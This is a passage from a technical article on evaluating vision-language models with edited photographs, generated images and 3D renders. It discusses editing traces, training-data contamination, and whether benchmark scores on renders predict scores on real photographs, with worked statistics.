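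Naming the part in the question might also make a model more likely to report seeing it. To test this, the researchers asked five of the models to list every visible part. The removed part was absent from 51 to 80% of the lists, but the models also left out 10 to 14% of the parts that were present. After correction for these omissions, the scores were within 8 points of those from the direct question, and the five models ranked in the same order.

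### The missing part or the marks of the eraser?

A model might encode that the handle is gone but still answer that it is there, because that is its usual output. The researchers tested for this in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that answered "not visible" for only 29% of the edited pictures. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to tell edited pictures from originals. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random edited picture above a random original, so guessing gives 0.5.

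The probe scored between 0.89 and 0.94 at every layer from the second onwards, while the model's own answer, given without reasoning first, scored 0.82. However, the probe learned to separate edited from unedited pictures, and the generative editor repaints the whole picture, often at a different size. The probe may therefore be detecting those changes instead of the missing part, so the gap in scores doesn't establish that the model sees the absence and fails to report it.

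Two findings suggest that the probe relies at least partly on such traces. It already scored 0.87 at the first layer. A probe trained on the model's values for just one region also did about as well with a region far from the removed part (0.734) as with the region where the part had been (0.727). If the probe detected the absence, it should have done much better where the part had been.

A better experiment would add a third version of each photograph, in which the same editor removes something irrelevant, such as a sticker, and leaves the part in place. A probe that can tell photographs missing the part from photographs missing the sticker can't be relying on traces the editor leaves in every edit. Renders avoid most of this problem because both images come straight from the same program, unless the builder composites them.

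Traces of editing can't easily explain the models' poor scores on the main question. The models saw one picture at a time and had no training on these pairs, and a model that noticed the editing would be more likely to say that the part was missing. The traces do matter once someone trains a model on such pairs. Annotators could often see them too, rating the edited pictures 2.8 on average for signs of editing, against 1.4 for the originals. A model might also detect traces that people miss. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports tests of 19 models in June and July 2026, in which the leading models spotted generated faces better than young adults did.

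### The same edit with two correct answers

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes editing traces useless as a cue by putting them in every pair. Each pair starts as two photographs of the same real place from different positions, and an image generator adds something to one of them. The two contradict each other if the other photograph shows the same spot without the addition, but not if that spot is out of frame or hidden behind something, as in Cao and colleagues' basketball example.

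A program finds suitable spots by matching small details between the two photographs. An area with many matches is visible in both, and an area far from any match is probably visible in only one. The generator's patch is then blended in with soft edges, and people check the result. The 300 pairs are split evenly between "consistent" and "inconsistent".

Twelve VLMs scored between 47.0% and 55.7% on 300 yes-or-no questions, and two of them called every pair consistent. Guessing gives 50% with a standard error of 2.9 points, and the best of twelve guessers would typically reach about 55%, so the scores are no evidence that any of the models can do the task. The same models did much better when asked which of two objects was closer to a third, with GPT-5.5 at 92.7%, so they could use the photographs for some purposes.

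The annotators knew where the edit was when they checked the labels, so their check doesn't show how well a viewer who didn't know would do. The generator could also add a "visual artifact" instead of an object. A strange smear in a corner visible in only one photograph counts as consistent, though a reasonable viewer might object to it.

Suhas and colleagues also control a counting test by choosing photographs rather than editing them. When both photographs show the same four chairs, a model can get the right answer by counting the chairs in one. When each photograph shows a chair that the other lacks, the model has to work out which chairs appear in both. Accuracy was 45.5 to 81.5% in the first case and 4.5 to 50.0% in the second. The second case also has more chairs to find, so some of the drop may be ordinary miscounting.

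### Answers that follow expectation

A model may answer wrongly about a missing part because it perceives the image poorly or because it relies on what it expects the object to look like. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two causes with PriVE-Bench, a set of 722 original images and 1,469 altered ones. The altered images include a bird with the wrong number of wings, a changed logo, and a brain scan in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. For each question, they record the correct answer and the answer that common expectation would give, then classify each response as correct, expected or other.

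| Model | Originals right | Altered images right | Altered images, expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% |

When models erred on altered images, they nearly always gave the answer that would be right for the usual case. On a yes-or-no question, that is the only possible wrong answer, so a model that guesses also appears to follow expectation. The open questions, which allow many wrong answers, are better evidence. Sun and colleagues reminded the models of the usual case before asking, which makes this a stress test. The models tested are more than a year old.

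Enlarging the changed region raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and a crop raised GPT-5's by 4.5, so part of their failure came from difficulty seeing small details. Five of the six open models got worse even with the aid that suited them better. These results give builders of rendered tests another reason to record how many pixels the edited part covers.

Sun and colleagues warn that the models' training data may have included their web images, that edits leave artefacts, and that generated images reflect the generator's biases. The last problem matters for a benchmark of unusual objects because a generator trained on millions of ordinary mugs may add a handle when prompted for a mug without one, so a person has to check every picture.

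### Images from a generator

Generated images are cheap to make, but how well they stand in for photographs depends heavily on the generator. In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed VLMs pictures of everyday things from 16 regions of the world, such as foods and sports, and asked which region each belongs to. They generated 4,916 pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. For 100 of the facts pictured, they also made pictures with an older generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had people find real photographs on the web.

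| Model | Web photographs | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83% | 63% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78% | 55% | 76% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68% | 47% | 67% |
| Average | 76.3% | 55.0% | 74.7% |

The models lost 21.3 points on pictures from the older generator and 1.7 on pictures from the newer one. A benchmark built on the older generator's pictures would have made the models look much worse than they were, and readers could not have told this from the scores alone.

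The 1.7-point difference amounts to one or two questions per model, which is weak evidence that the two kinds of picture are interchangeable. If a dozen of a model's answers differ between the two sets, the standard error of the difference is already about 3.5 points. The comparison also covers only one kind of question, and recognising a dish is much more forgiving than judging whether a shadow points the right way. Some of the web photographs could also have been in the models' training data, which may have made them easier.

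Three people checked a sample of 500 of the 4,916 generated pictures and rejected 27 by majority vote. At that rate, about 265 pictures in the full set don't show what they should. Rendering avoids this kind of mistake unless someone mislabels the 3D model.

### Four sources of test images

| | Staged photographs | Edited photographs | Generated images | Renders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness of labels | Approximate: Barbu and colleagues' rotations are right to about 20 degrees | The removed or added part is known; depth and lighting usually aren't | Only the prompt is known, so people must check the picture | Exact for anything in the scene file |
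| Control | Room, pose and viewpoint, but not damage, and rarely the same object twice | One local change, though a generative editor may alter the rest | Wording only; the rest of the scene can change too | Any value, one at a time |
| Cost | About 50 cents per photograph kept, in 2019 | One edit and several human checks per image | Very low per image, plus checking | High for the first scene, then seconds of computing per variant |
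| Realism | Complete | High outside the edit | Depends on the generator | Depends on the 3D models, materials and renderer |
| Edit traces | None | Usually some, and only in the altered version | Throughout the image | None after re-rendering; possible after compositing |
| Risk that test images were in the training data | Low when new, rising after publication | High for the original, low for a new edit | Low for the image itself, but the generator may share training data with the model | Lowest for new scenes, higher for published ones |

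Edited photographs work well for questions about one visible part of an ordinary object, when the test needs hundreds of different objects but not exact geometry. They work poorly for questions about lighting or viewpoint, because a photograph alone lacks the 3D mesh that Kar and colleagues needed for relighting.

### When the test images are in the training data

Contamination means that a model has trained on the test images or close copies of them, so its score partly measures memory. Photographs from the web are the most likely to be contaminated. The untouched pictures in *MissingBench-Verified* were all on Wikimedia Commons before any of the nine models existed. Training on them could raise a model's scores on the originals, and might lower its scores on the edits if it remembers the photograph with the part in place.

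Barbu and colleagues forbade training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around each photograph, which testers remove before use. Anyone who suspects that the photographs have leaked into a training set can search it for the border. This works only if the training set is open to inspection and the border has survived any cropping or resizing.

Fresh renders give stronger protection against memorisation. No earlier model can have memorised a newly rendered image of a new mug, seen from 37 degrees with the handle turned, because the image did not exist when that model was trained. After a benchmark becomes public, its builder can change the random seed, the layout and the part edits, and render another labelled set with little extra work.

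This protection weakens if the scenes come from published collections. Anyone can use Objaverse's objects, including developers who want training images. *DINOv3* describes training part of a system on Hypersim, the collection of indoor scenes that Khangaonkar and colleagues used for their contradictory views. A picture of a Hypersim room from a new camera position, or a new render of an Objaverse mug, may therefore show something the model was already trained on.

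Releasing the rendering program has a similar effect. A developer can use it to make a million training images with the same ten kinds of error, and the next new test set will look like them. The model's score will rise, but Esfahani and colleagues' results with new ways of making each error suggest that much of the gain would disappear on images from other sources. Image generators cause a less visible kind of leakage. The generator and the VLM probably learned from many of the same web photographs, so a newly generated picture of a mug may still resemble the mugs that the VLM recognizes best.

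A builder can keep some objects and some methods of making errors private, and can measure contamination directly. This takes one published test set, one fresh set from the same program, and an older model whose training ended before the publication:

**contamination = (published − fresh) for the new model − (published − fresh) for the old model**

Suppose the new model scores 86% on the published set and 78% on the fresh one, while the old model scores 71% and 69%. Judging by the old model, the fresh set is about 2 points harder, and the other 6 points of the new model's drop are probably due to memorization of the published set. With 1,000 independent images in each set, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.7 points, so 6 points is just enough to take seriously. If the images show only a few dozen objects, they are not independent, and 6 points is not enough.

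## Do results on renders carry over to photographs?

New renders protect a benchmark against memorisation, but most people who read its scores want to know how the models will do on photographs. Results can carry over in three ways. A model can give the same answer on a render and a photograph of the same scene, several models can rank in the same order on renders and photographs, or a model can get the same score on both.

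If each model gives the same answer on a render as on a photograph of the same scene, the models' scores and ranking will also be the same on both kinds of image. Matching scores don't guarantee matching answers, because a model that scores 80% on both may fail on different scenes in each. The ranking can also match when the scores don't, for example if every model scores 30 points lower on photographs.

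### Measuring the match

The agreement rate is the share of scenes on which a model is right about both the render and the photograph, or wrong about both. Measuring it requires photographing each rendered scene. The rate should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a model gets 80% of renders and 80% of photographs right, chance alone would produce agreement on 68% of scenes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an agreement rate of 70% would be barely above chance.

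Comparing models takes only two scores per model, one on renders (x) and one on photographs (y). The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages, it is

**r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)**

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

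**ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))**

Both run from −1 to 1, and 1 is a perfect match.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project that compares robot policies in simulation and in the real world. A model's rank violation is the largest difference in photograph score between it and any model that the renders wrongly rank above or below it. MMRV is the average of these violations over all models, so it is zero when renders and photographs rank the models in the same order.

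Here are four made-up models, with two possible sets of photograph scores:

| Model | Renders | Photographs, case 1 | Photographs, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 52% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Pearson | | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Spearman | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 1 point | 10 points |

In case 1, the renders get only A and B in the wrong order. Each is off by one rank, so

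**ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.80**

The two models are 2 points apart on photographs, and no other pair is out of order, so

**MMRV = (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1 point**

For Pearson, the products add up to 520 and the two sums of squares are 500 and 628:

**r = 520 / √(500 × 628) = 0.93**

In case 2, ranking the models by their results on renders puts only C and D in the wrong order. The Spearman correlation is the same, but now the mistake matters, because someone who picked D for its top score on renders would get a model 20 points worse than C.

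Photographs were easier than renders, by 18 points on average in case 1, but none of these measures shows this. The builder has to compare the average scores to see it.

### The same scene, rendered and photographed

Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room. They modelled a studio in 3D from reference pictures and reproduced its lighting with an environment map. Some objects came from a published collection of household items that includes 3D models, and they bought and scanned the others.

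For each object, they picked ten renders with realistic positions, five that the classifier ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong. They put the real object in the same position and photographed it with a hand-held iPhone. An app they had written laid the render, or only its edges, over the camera's picture to help line up the shot.

ResNet-18 was right about both the render and the photograph, or wrong about both, in 85% of cases. Agreement tended to be higher for objects such as the bowl, mug and sandal than for metallic ones such as the hammer and drill. Each object had ten photographs, so a single photograph changes its agreement rate by 10 percentage points, and a comparison of any two objects is weak evidence.

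The cases were chosen so that the classifier was right on half the renders and wrong on the other half. If its results on the photographs were unrelated to its results on the renders, the two would agree 50% of the time, whatever the classifier's accuracy. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that results on the renders predicted something about results on the photographs.

But the 85% doesn't convert into an accuracy on photographs. It is the average of two rates, the share of right renders that stayed right and the share of wrong renders that stayed wrong. Neither can exceed 100%, so each is at least 70%. Expected accuracy on photographs is

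**share of renders right × share that stay right + share of renders wrong × share that become right**

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of a benchmark's renders right. If it gets the matching photograph right for every render it got right, and wrong for 70% of the renders it got wrong, it will get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 93% of the photographs right. If the two rates are swapped, to 70% and 100%, it will get 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 63% right. Averaging the two rates gives an agreement rate of 85% in both cases. Leclerc and colleagues plot the two rates separately for each object, which is the right way to report such a test.

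The bound also implies that at least 70% of the failures on renders carried over to photographs, whereas in the film by Ruan and colleagues, about half of the failures that their search had found with an image generator disappeared. Failures should carry over more often from a scanned copy of the same object in a copy of the same room than from a generated picture.

Some of the disagreement between renders and photographs may come from camera position rather than rendering. A hand-held phone is never in exactly the right place, and a shift of a few millimetres can change a classifier's answer. Photographing each scene twice and measuring how often the classifier gives both photographs the same answer would show the highest agreement that a render could reach. If that were 90%, then 85% agreement between renders and photographs would be close to the maximum.

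The test also covered only one classifier and a room that the researchers had modelled specially. A benchmark made from downloaded 3D models usually has no real counterpart to compare with.

### Counting chess pieces

In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) tested VLMs on Blender renders of chessboards and poker tables, with questions such as how many pieces are on the board. To check the renders, they recreated 80 of the chess scenes with a real board and pieces, ten scenes for each count from one to eight pieces, and compared eight VLMs' answers on the two sets.

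For six of the models, the Pearson and Spearman correlations were both above 0.99. For Gemma3-4B, the Pearson correlation was 0.91 and the Spearman correlation was 0.93. For Gemma3-12B, they were 0.75 and 0.64.

These figures measure something easier than Leclerc and colleagues' 85%, although they look much stronger. Before computing the correlations, Arnould and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the ten scenes with the same number of pieces and over several wordings of the question, which left eight pairs of averages per model. With eight pairs, swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.976, so a value above 0.99 means that the order matched exactly, apart from any ties. Any model whose average answer rises with the number of pieces on both kinds of image will score above 0.99.

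A model that counted every rendered board correctly but always reported one piece too few on photographs would have 100% accuracy on renders and 0% on photographs, yet both correlations would be 1. The high values are therefore evidence that the models' counts follow the number of pieces in both settings, but not that the models make the same mistakes in both. The low values for Gemma3-12B are more informative, because a model has to behave quite differently on the two sets to score so low on such an easy measure.

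The range of one to eight pieces also leaves out the hardest boards. In the rendered test, GPT-4.1 was right on 94% of boards with one to four pieces and 54% of those with ten or more. A better check would include crowded boards and compare the error on each render with the error on its photograph.

### The same question about different scenes

*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 VLMs on renders and photographs. It tests whether a model can help document the work of solar panel installers or car repairers. The benchmark has 1,378 rendered images and eleven Blender environments, including a roof with panels and a car park with damaged vehicles.

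The renders imitate photos taken on a worker's phone. For each scene, the program picks a phone with a particular lens and sensor, and path tracing reproduces that lens's blur. In 15% of the images the phone has focused on the wrong thing, and another 15% simulate a shaking hand. The program then adds sensor noise, shifts the colours and compresses the file as a phone would.

Three of the questions have a counterpart in photographs:

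- **Tape measure.** In the renders, the tape stands between a roof and a solar panel, and the model reads the number where the panel's frame crosses it. The photographs show a tape held against things like monitors, tables and a fence, with 133 readings in 84 pictures. An answer must be within an eighth of an inch.
- **Side of the car.** The model says whether it sees the front, the rear, the driver's side or the passenger's side. There are 117 photographs.
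- **Severity of the damage.** The model calls a dent, scratch or patch of rust minor, moderate or severe, according to its area. There are 59 photographs.

The photographs don't show the rendered scenes, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate, only compare scores. The averages and the MMRV in this table follow from the 22 pairs of scores that Perrault and colleagues publish for each question:

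| | Tape measure | Side of the car | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on renders | 11.9% | 81.6% | 57.5% |
| Average on photographs | 17.8% | 82.4% | 52.5% |
| Spearman | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Pearson | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| MMRV | 11.5 points | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |

The order of difficulty was the same in both sets, with the tape measure hardest and the side of the car easiest. The correlations are also far from zero, but two vision tests usually correlate because strong models do well on both. In the same benchmark, the models' scores on two different rendered tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.69. One task was answering questions about the scene, and the other was judging whether the picture was good enough to serve as proof of the work. The correlation of 0.68 between rendered and photographed tapes could therefore reflect general ability as much as anything specific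 to tapes.

The severity question has the lowest correlation, but it is better evidence that results carry over, because general ability doesn't explain who did well on it. The four models that read rendered tapes best were also the four best on photographed tapes, but they scored below average on severity, with 50.5% on renders and 46.8% on photographs. Results on renders correctly predicted that these otherwise strong models would do poorly on this question.

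### Where the scores diverge

Here are some of the models whose scores changed most, with two that hardly changed on one of the questions:

| Model | Tape, renders | Tape, photographs | Severity, renders | Severity, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 35% | 63% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18% | 21% | 37% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 54% | 54% |
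| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 11% | 64% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4% | 27% | 60% | 58% |

GPT-6 Luna's drop from 64% to 36% is the largest change in either direction. Each score has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference is more than three standard errors. With 66 comparisons, a gap this large would still appear somewhere by chance about 6% of the time. The drop is probably real, but nobody has explained it.

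GLM-5.3 Flash's rise on tapes is less impressive than it looks. Perrault and colleagues left out the 54 of 133 photographed readings on which the model ran out of output length. It got 27% of the remaining 79 right, or about 21. Counting the unfinished answers as wrong lowers the score to 16%, close to the average. Leaving them out probably helped the model, because its longest outputs are likely to be on the readings that are hardest for it.

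Small samples also lower the correlations. The rendered scores for the side of the car are all multiples of 1/23, so they seem to come from only 23 images. A score of 80% on 23 images has a standard error of 8 points. With more images, the Spearman correlation between the rankings might be higher than 0.79.

A user who wants to choose between two models needs to know how often the better one on renders is also better on photographs. The published scores allow a count over all pairs of models:

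| Lead on renders | Tape measure | Side of the car | Severity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 105 of 115 | 111 of 119 | 99 of 119 | 89% |
| Less than 10 points | 59 of 102 | 61 of 89 | 61 of 105 | 61% |

The table leaves out pairs that tied on renders and counts a tie on photographs as a failure. A lead of at least 10 points on renders carried over to photographs nearly nine times in ten, but a smaller lead was only weak evidence of one on photographs. These percentages are rough because the pairs overlap, with each model appearing in 21 of them. GPT-6 Luna accounts for half of the 18 reversals on severity among the larger leads.

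### Sometimes the renders are harder, sometimes the photographs

The tape was easier to read in photographs, and the damage was easier to judge in renders. Results from other benchmarks also differ on which kind of image is harder.

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, showed models two pictures of different arrangements of household objects and asked which objects appear in both. About 45% of the 10,500 pairs are photographs that four of the researchers took, and the rest are renders from Unreal Engine 5.4. The renders were generally harder, though the difference was small for the weakest models, as one would expect if they solve almost nothing in either set.

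Ross and colleagues suggest that their renders were harder because the program placed objects on unusual backgrounds, such as green marble or aluminium, and limited their size to prevent overlap, so a rubber duck can be as big as a remote control. Their photographs show real objects at their real sizes on simple backgrounds. The models may also have been less used to rendered images, and the test can't separate these explanations because no photograph shows a rendered arrangement. The models are more than a year old, and the best of them, GPT-4o, got only 35% of the whole set right.

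Real videos were harder than rendered ones in *4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026). *4DCodeBench* gave 18 models videos of moving things, such as falling blocks, cloth or poured liquid, and had each model write a program that rebuilds the scene in 3D. Half of the 200 videos are real footage, and half are physics simulations rendered in Blender.

Rebuilt videos were less similar to the originals for real footage than for rendered footage, by 0.88 standard deviations. Accuracy on questions about the rebuilt events, such as whether an object ends up in the right place, was also lower for real footage, by 0.73 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen real scene would score below a randomly chosen rendered one about 73% of the time on similarity and 70% of the time on the questions.

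Much of this gap may come from how the test was built. The models' programs render their scenes in Blender, which also produced the synthetic originals, so a perfect reconstruction could match a synthetic video pixel for pixel but could never match a real one, which has camera noise and worn surfaces. The two halves also differ in content, since the real clips include robots handling objects and web footage of everyday events, while the researchers designed the simulations themselves.

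The benchmark's combined scores for its synthetic and real halves aren't comparable either. For synthetic scenes, Shen and colleagues measure shape and motion against the exact 3D data. For real scenes, they have to estimate depth and motion from the video with other vision models, whose errors affect the score.

The gap between scores on renders and photographs varies across these studies, so no single correction works for every render score. The gap also varies for generated images, where Tan and colleagues found a difference of 21 points with one generator and 2 with its successor.

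### Where the gap comes from

The domain gap, the difference between renders and photographs that can change a model's performance, includes at least two things. Renders may look different from photographs of the same scene, and they may show different scenes. A builder who has photographs of some scenes and renders of the same scenes can separate the two:

**photographs − benchmark renders = (photographs − matching renders) + (matching renders − benchmark renders)**

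Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark's renders, 75% on photographs and 70% on renders that copy those photographs. Of the 15-point gap between the benchmark's renders and the photographs, 5 points come from appearance and 10 from content, so better rendering can't remove those 10.

Materials are the best-supported cause related to appearance. According to Leclerc and colleagues, ordinary scanning, which builds a 3D model from photographs, can't capture how metallic or reflective a surface is. It tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so a bright streak on a scanned hammer stays in place when the camera moves, whereas a real highlight would move. They adjusted the reflectance and roughness of their 3D models by hand and suggest that more careful adjustment might raise agreement for metal objects, though they didn't test this. A mostly matt object, such as a sandal,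 loses much less in a scan.

The camera is another possible cause. A default render is perfectly sharp and free of noise, unlike a phone picture. Perrault and colleagues imitated a phone camera in detail, but they didn't test the same models on renders without these effects, so nobody knows how much the imitation contributed to the match. Rendering the same set with and without the noise, blur and compression would be an easy way to find out.

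What an image shows can affect scores more than whether it is a render or a photograph. In *RealityBench*, the models averaged 71% on questions about renders that met the benchmark's standard for an acceptable photograph, and 50% on the rest. That 21-point difference comes entirely from which renders the builder counts, and it is larger than the average gap between renders and photographs on any of the three matched questions. The models also read a car's 17-character identification number better when its text covered more pixels (correlation 0.71). If the real camera is closer to the tape than the virtual one, the photographs will be easier to read for a reason unrelated to rendering.

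The questions and labels can differ too. A photograph of a car from the corner shows two sides, and Perrault and colleagues accepted either as the answer. Their renders show the car nearly straight on, so only one answer is right. The nearly identical averages for the side of the car, 81.6% and 82.4%, could therefore be a coincidence, with the easier marking rule making up for harder pictures. For the severity of damage, the labels for renders are based on the exact area of the dent, but one of the researchers judged the photographs by eye, so some of the 5-point drop on photographs may come from that person's errors.

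A robot adds another source of mismatch, because its next picture depends on its last movement. If the simulated arm stops a centimetre past where the real arm stops, every later image differs, even with perfect rendering. SIMPLER deals with appearance and movement separately. It places a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects, and tunes the simulated arm until its movements match recordings of the real one.

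### When a render score can stand in for a photograph score

A render score is a reasonable substitute for a photograph score when the user is choosing between models that are far apart on the specific question the user cares about. In *RealityBench*, a lead of 10 points or more on renders usually held on photographs. A model's average over many rendered questions would have been a poor guide to its score on severity. GPT-6 Astra was among the best models on the benchmark overall but scored 42% on severity with both renders and photographs.

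Rendered images can also stand in for photographs when the user wants to know which way a change in the scene affects a model. If the model scores 8 points lower on photographs than on renders for every variant of a scene, the difference between any two variants is the same in both. Ge and colleagues found the same trends on real images as in their rendered sweeps, and a model they trained on renders also recognised open and closed objects in real photographs. But if the gap between renders and photographs varies from one variant to another, the rendered difference may be wrong. This could happen when comparing a wooden handle with a steel one, because wood renders well and steel renders badly.

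A render score can't show whether a model meets an absolute standard on photographs. If a factory needs a model that catches 95% of missing handles, a score of 96% on renders isn't enough evidence, because published scores on renders can be higher or lower than on photographs, by as much as 28 points for a single model. A difference of a few points on renders also isn't enough to choose between two models.

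A result on renders is least trustworthy as a guide to photographs when the model has trained on renders from the same program. LLaVA's performance fell when Esfahani and colleagues made the same errors by other methods, even without switching to photographs. Photographs would probably lower it further.

There is little evidence on whether results for deliberate errors carry over to photographs. The three matched questions in *RealityBench* are about ordinary objects and visible damage, and the rebuilt room and chessboards contained no deliberate errors. Builders could test some errors directly, because anyone can photograph a mug without a handle or a car without a wheel. But only an edited photograph could show a shadow that points towards the lamp, which brings back the problem of editing traces.

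### Photographing a sample of the scenes

The direct solution is to rebuild some of the rendered scenes and photograph them. This takes fewer photographs than comparing unrelated sets, because the render and the photograph share the same difficulties. For different, independent scenes and a small gap, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about

**√(share of scenes where the two disagree / number of scenes)**

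If a model is right on only one version of the scene, render or photograph, in 15% of scenes, as in the rebuilt room, then the standard error of the difference in scores over 100 scenes is √(0.15 / 100), or 3.9 points. With 100 renders and 100 unrelated photographs, and scores near 80%, the standard error would be 5.7 points. Reducing it to 3.9 would take about 213 of each.

The builder can then correct the score of the full benchmark. Suppose a model gets 74% on 2,000 renders. On 100 of those scenes, which the builder has rebuilt, it gets 76% on the renders and 70% on the photographs. The estimate for photographs of all 2,000 scenes is

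**74 + (70 − 76) = 68%**

with a margin of error of about 8 points, nearly all of it from the 100 rebuilt scenes. The 100 must be a random sample of the benchmark. If the builder instead picks half of them because the model got them right and half because it got them wrong, as Leclerc and colleagues did, the correction will be biased unless the builder weights the two halves by how common they are.

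For the mug benchmark, the builder could buy 100 cheap mugs of different kinds and scan them. The builder would then photograph each mug with a phone on a tripod, saw off the handle, smooth the stump and photograph the mug again. This gives 100 matched pairs of photographs with no traces of image editing, and the builder can render the same pairs from the scans. White porcelain is glossy, so the builder should first check that the highlights in the renders move as they do on the real mugs.
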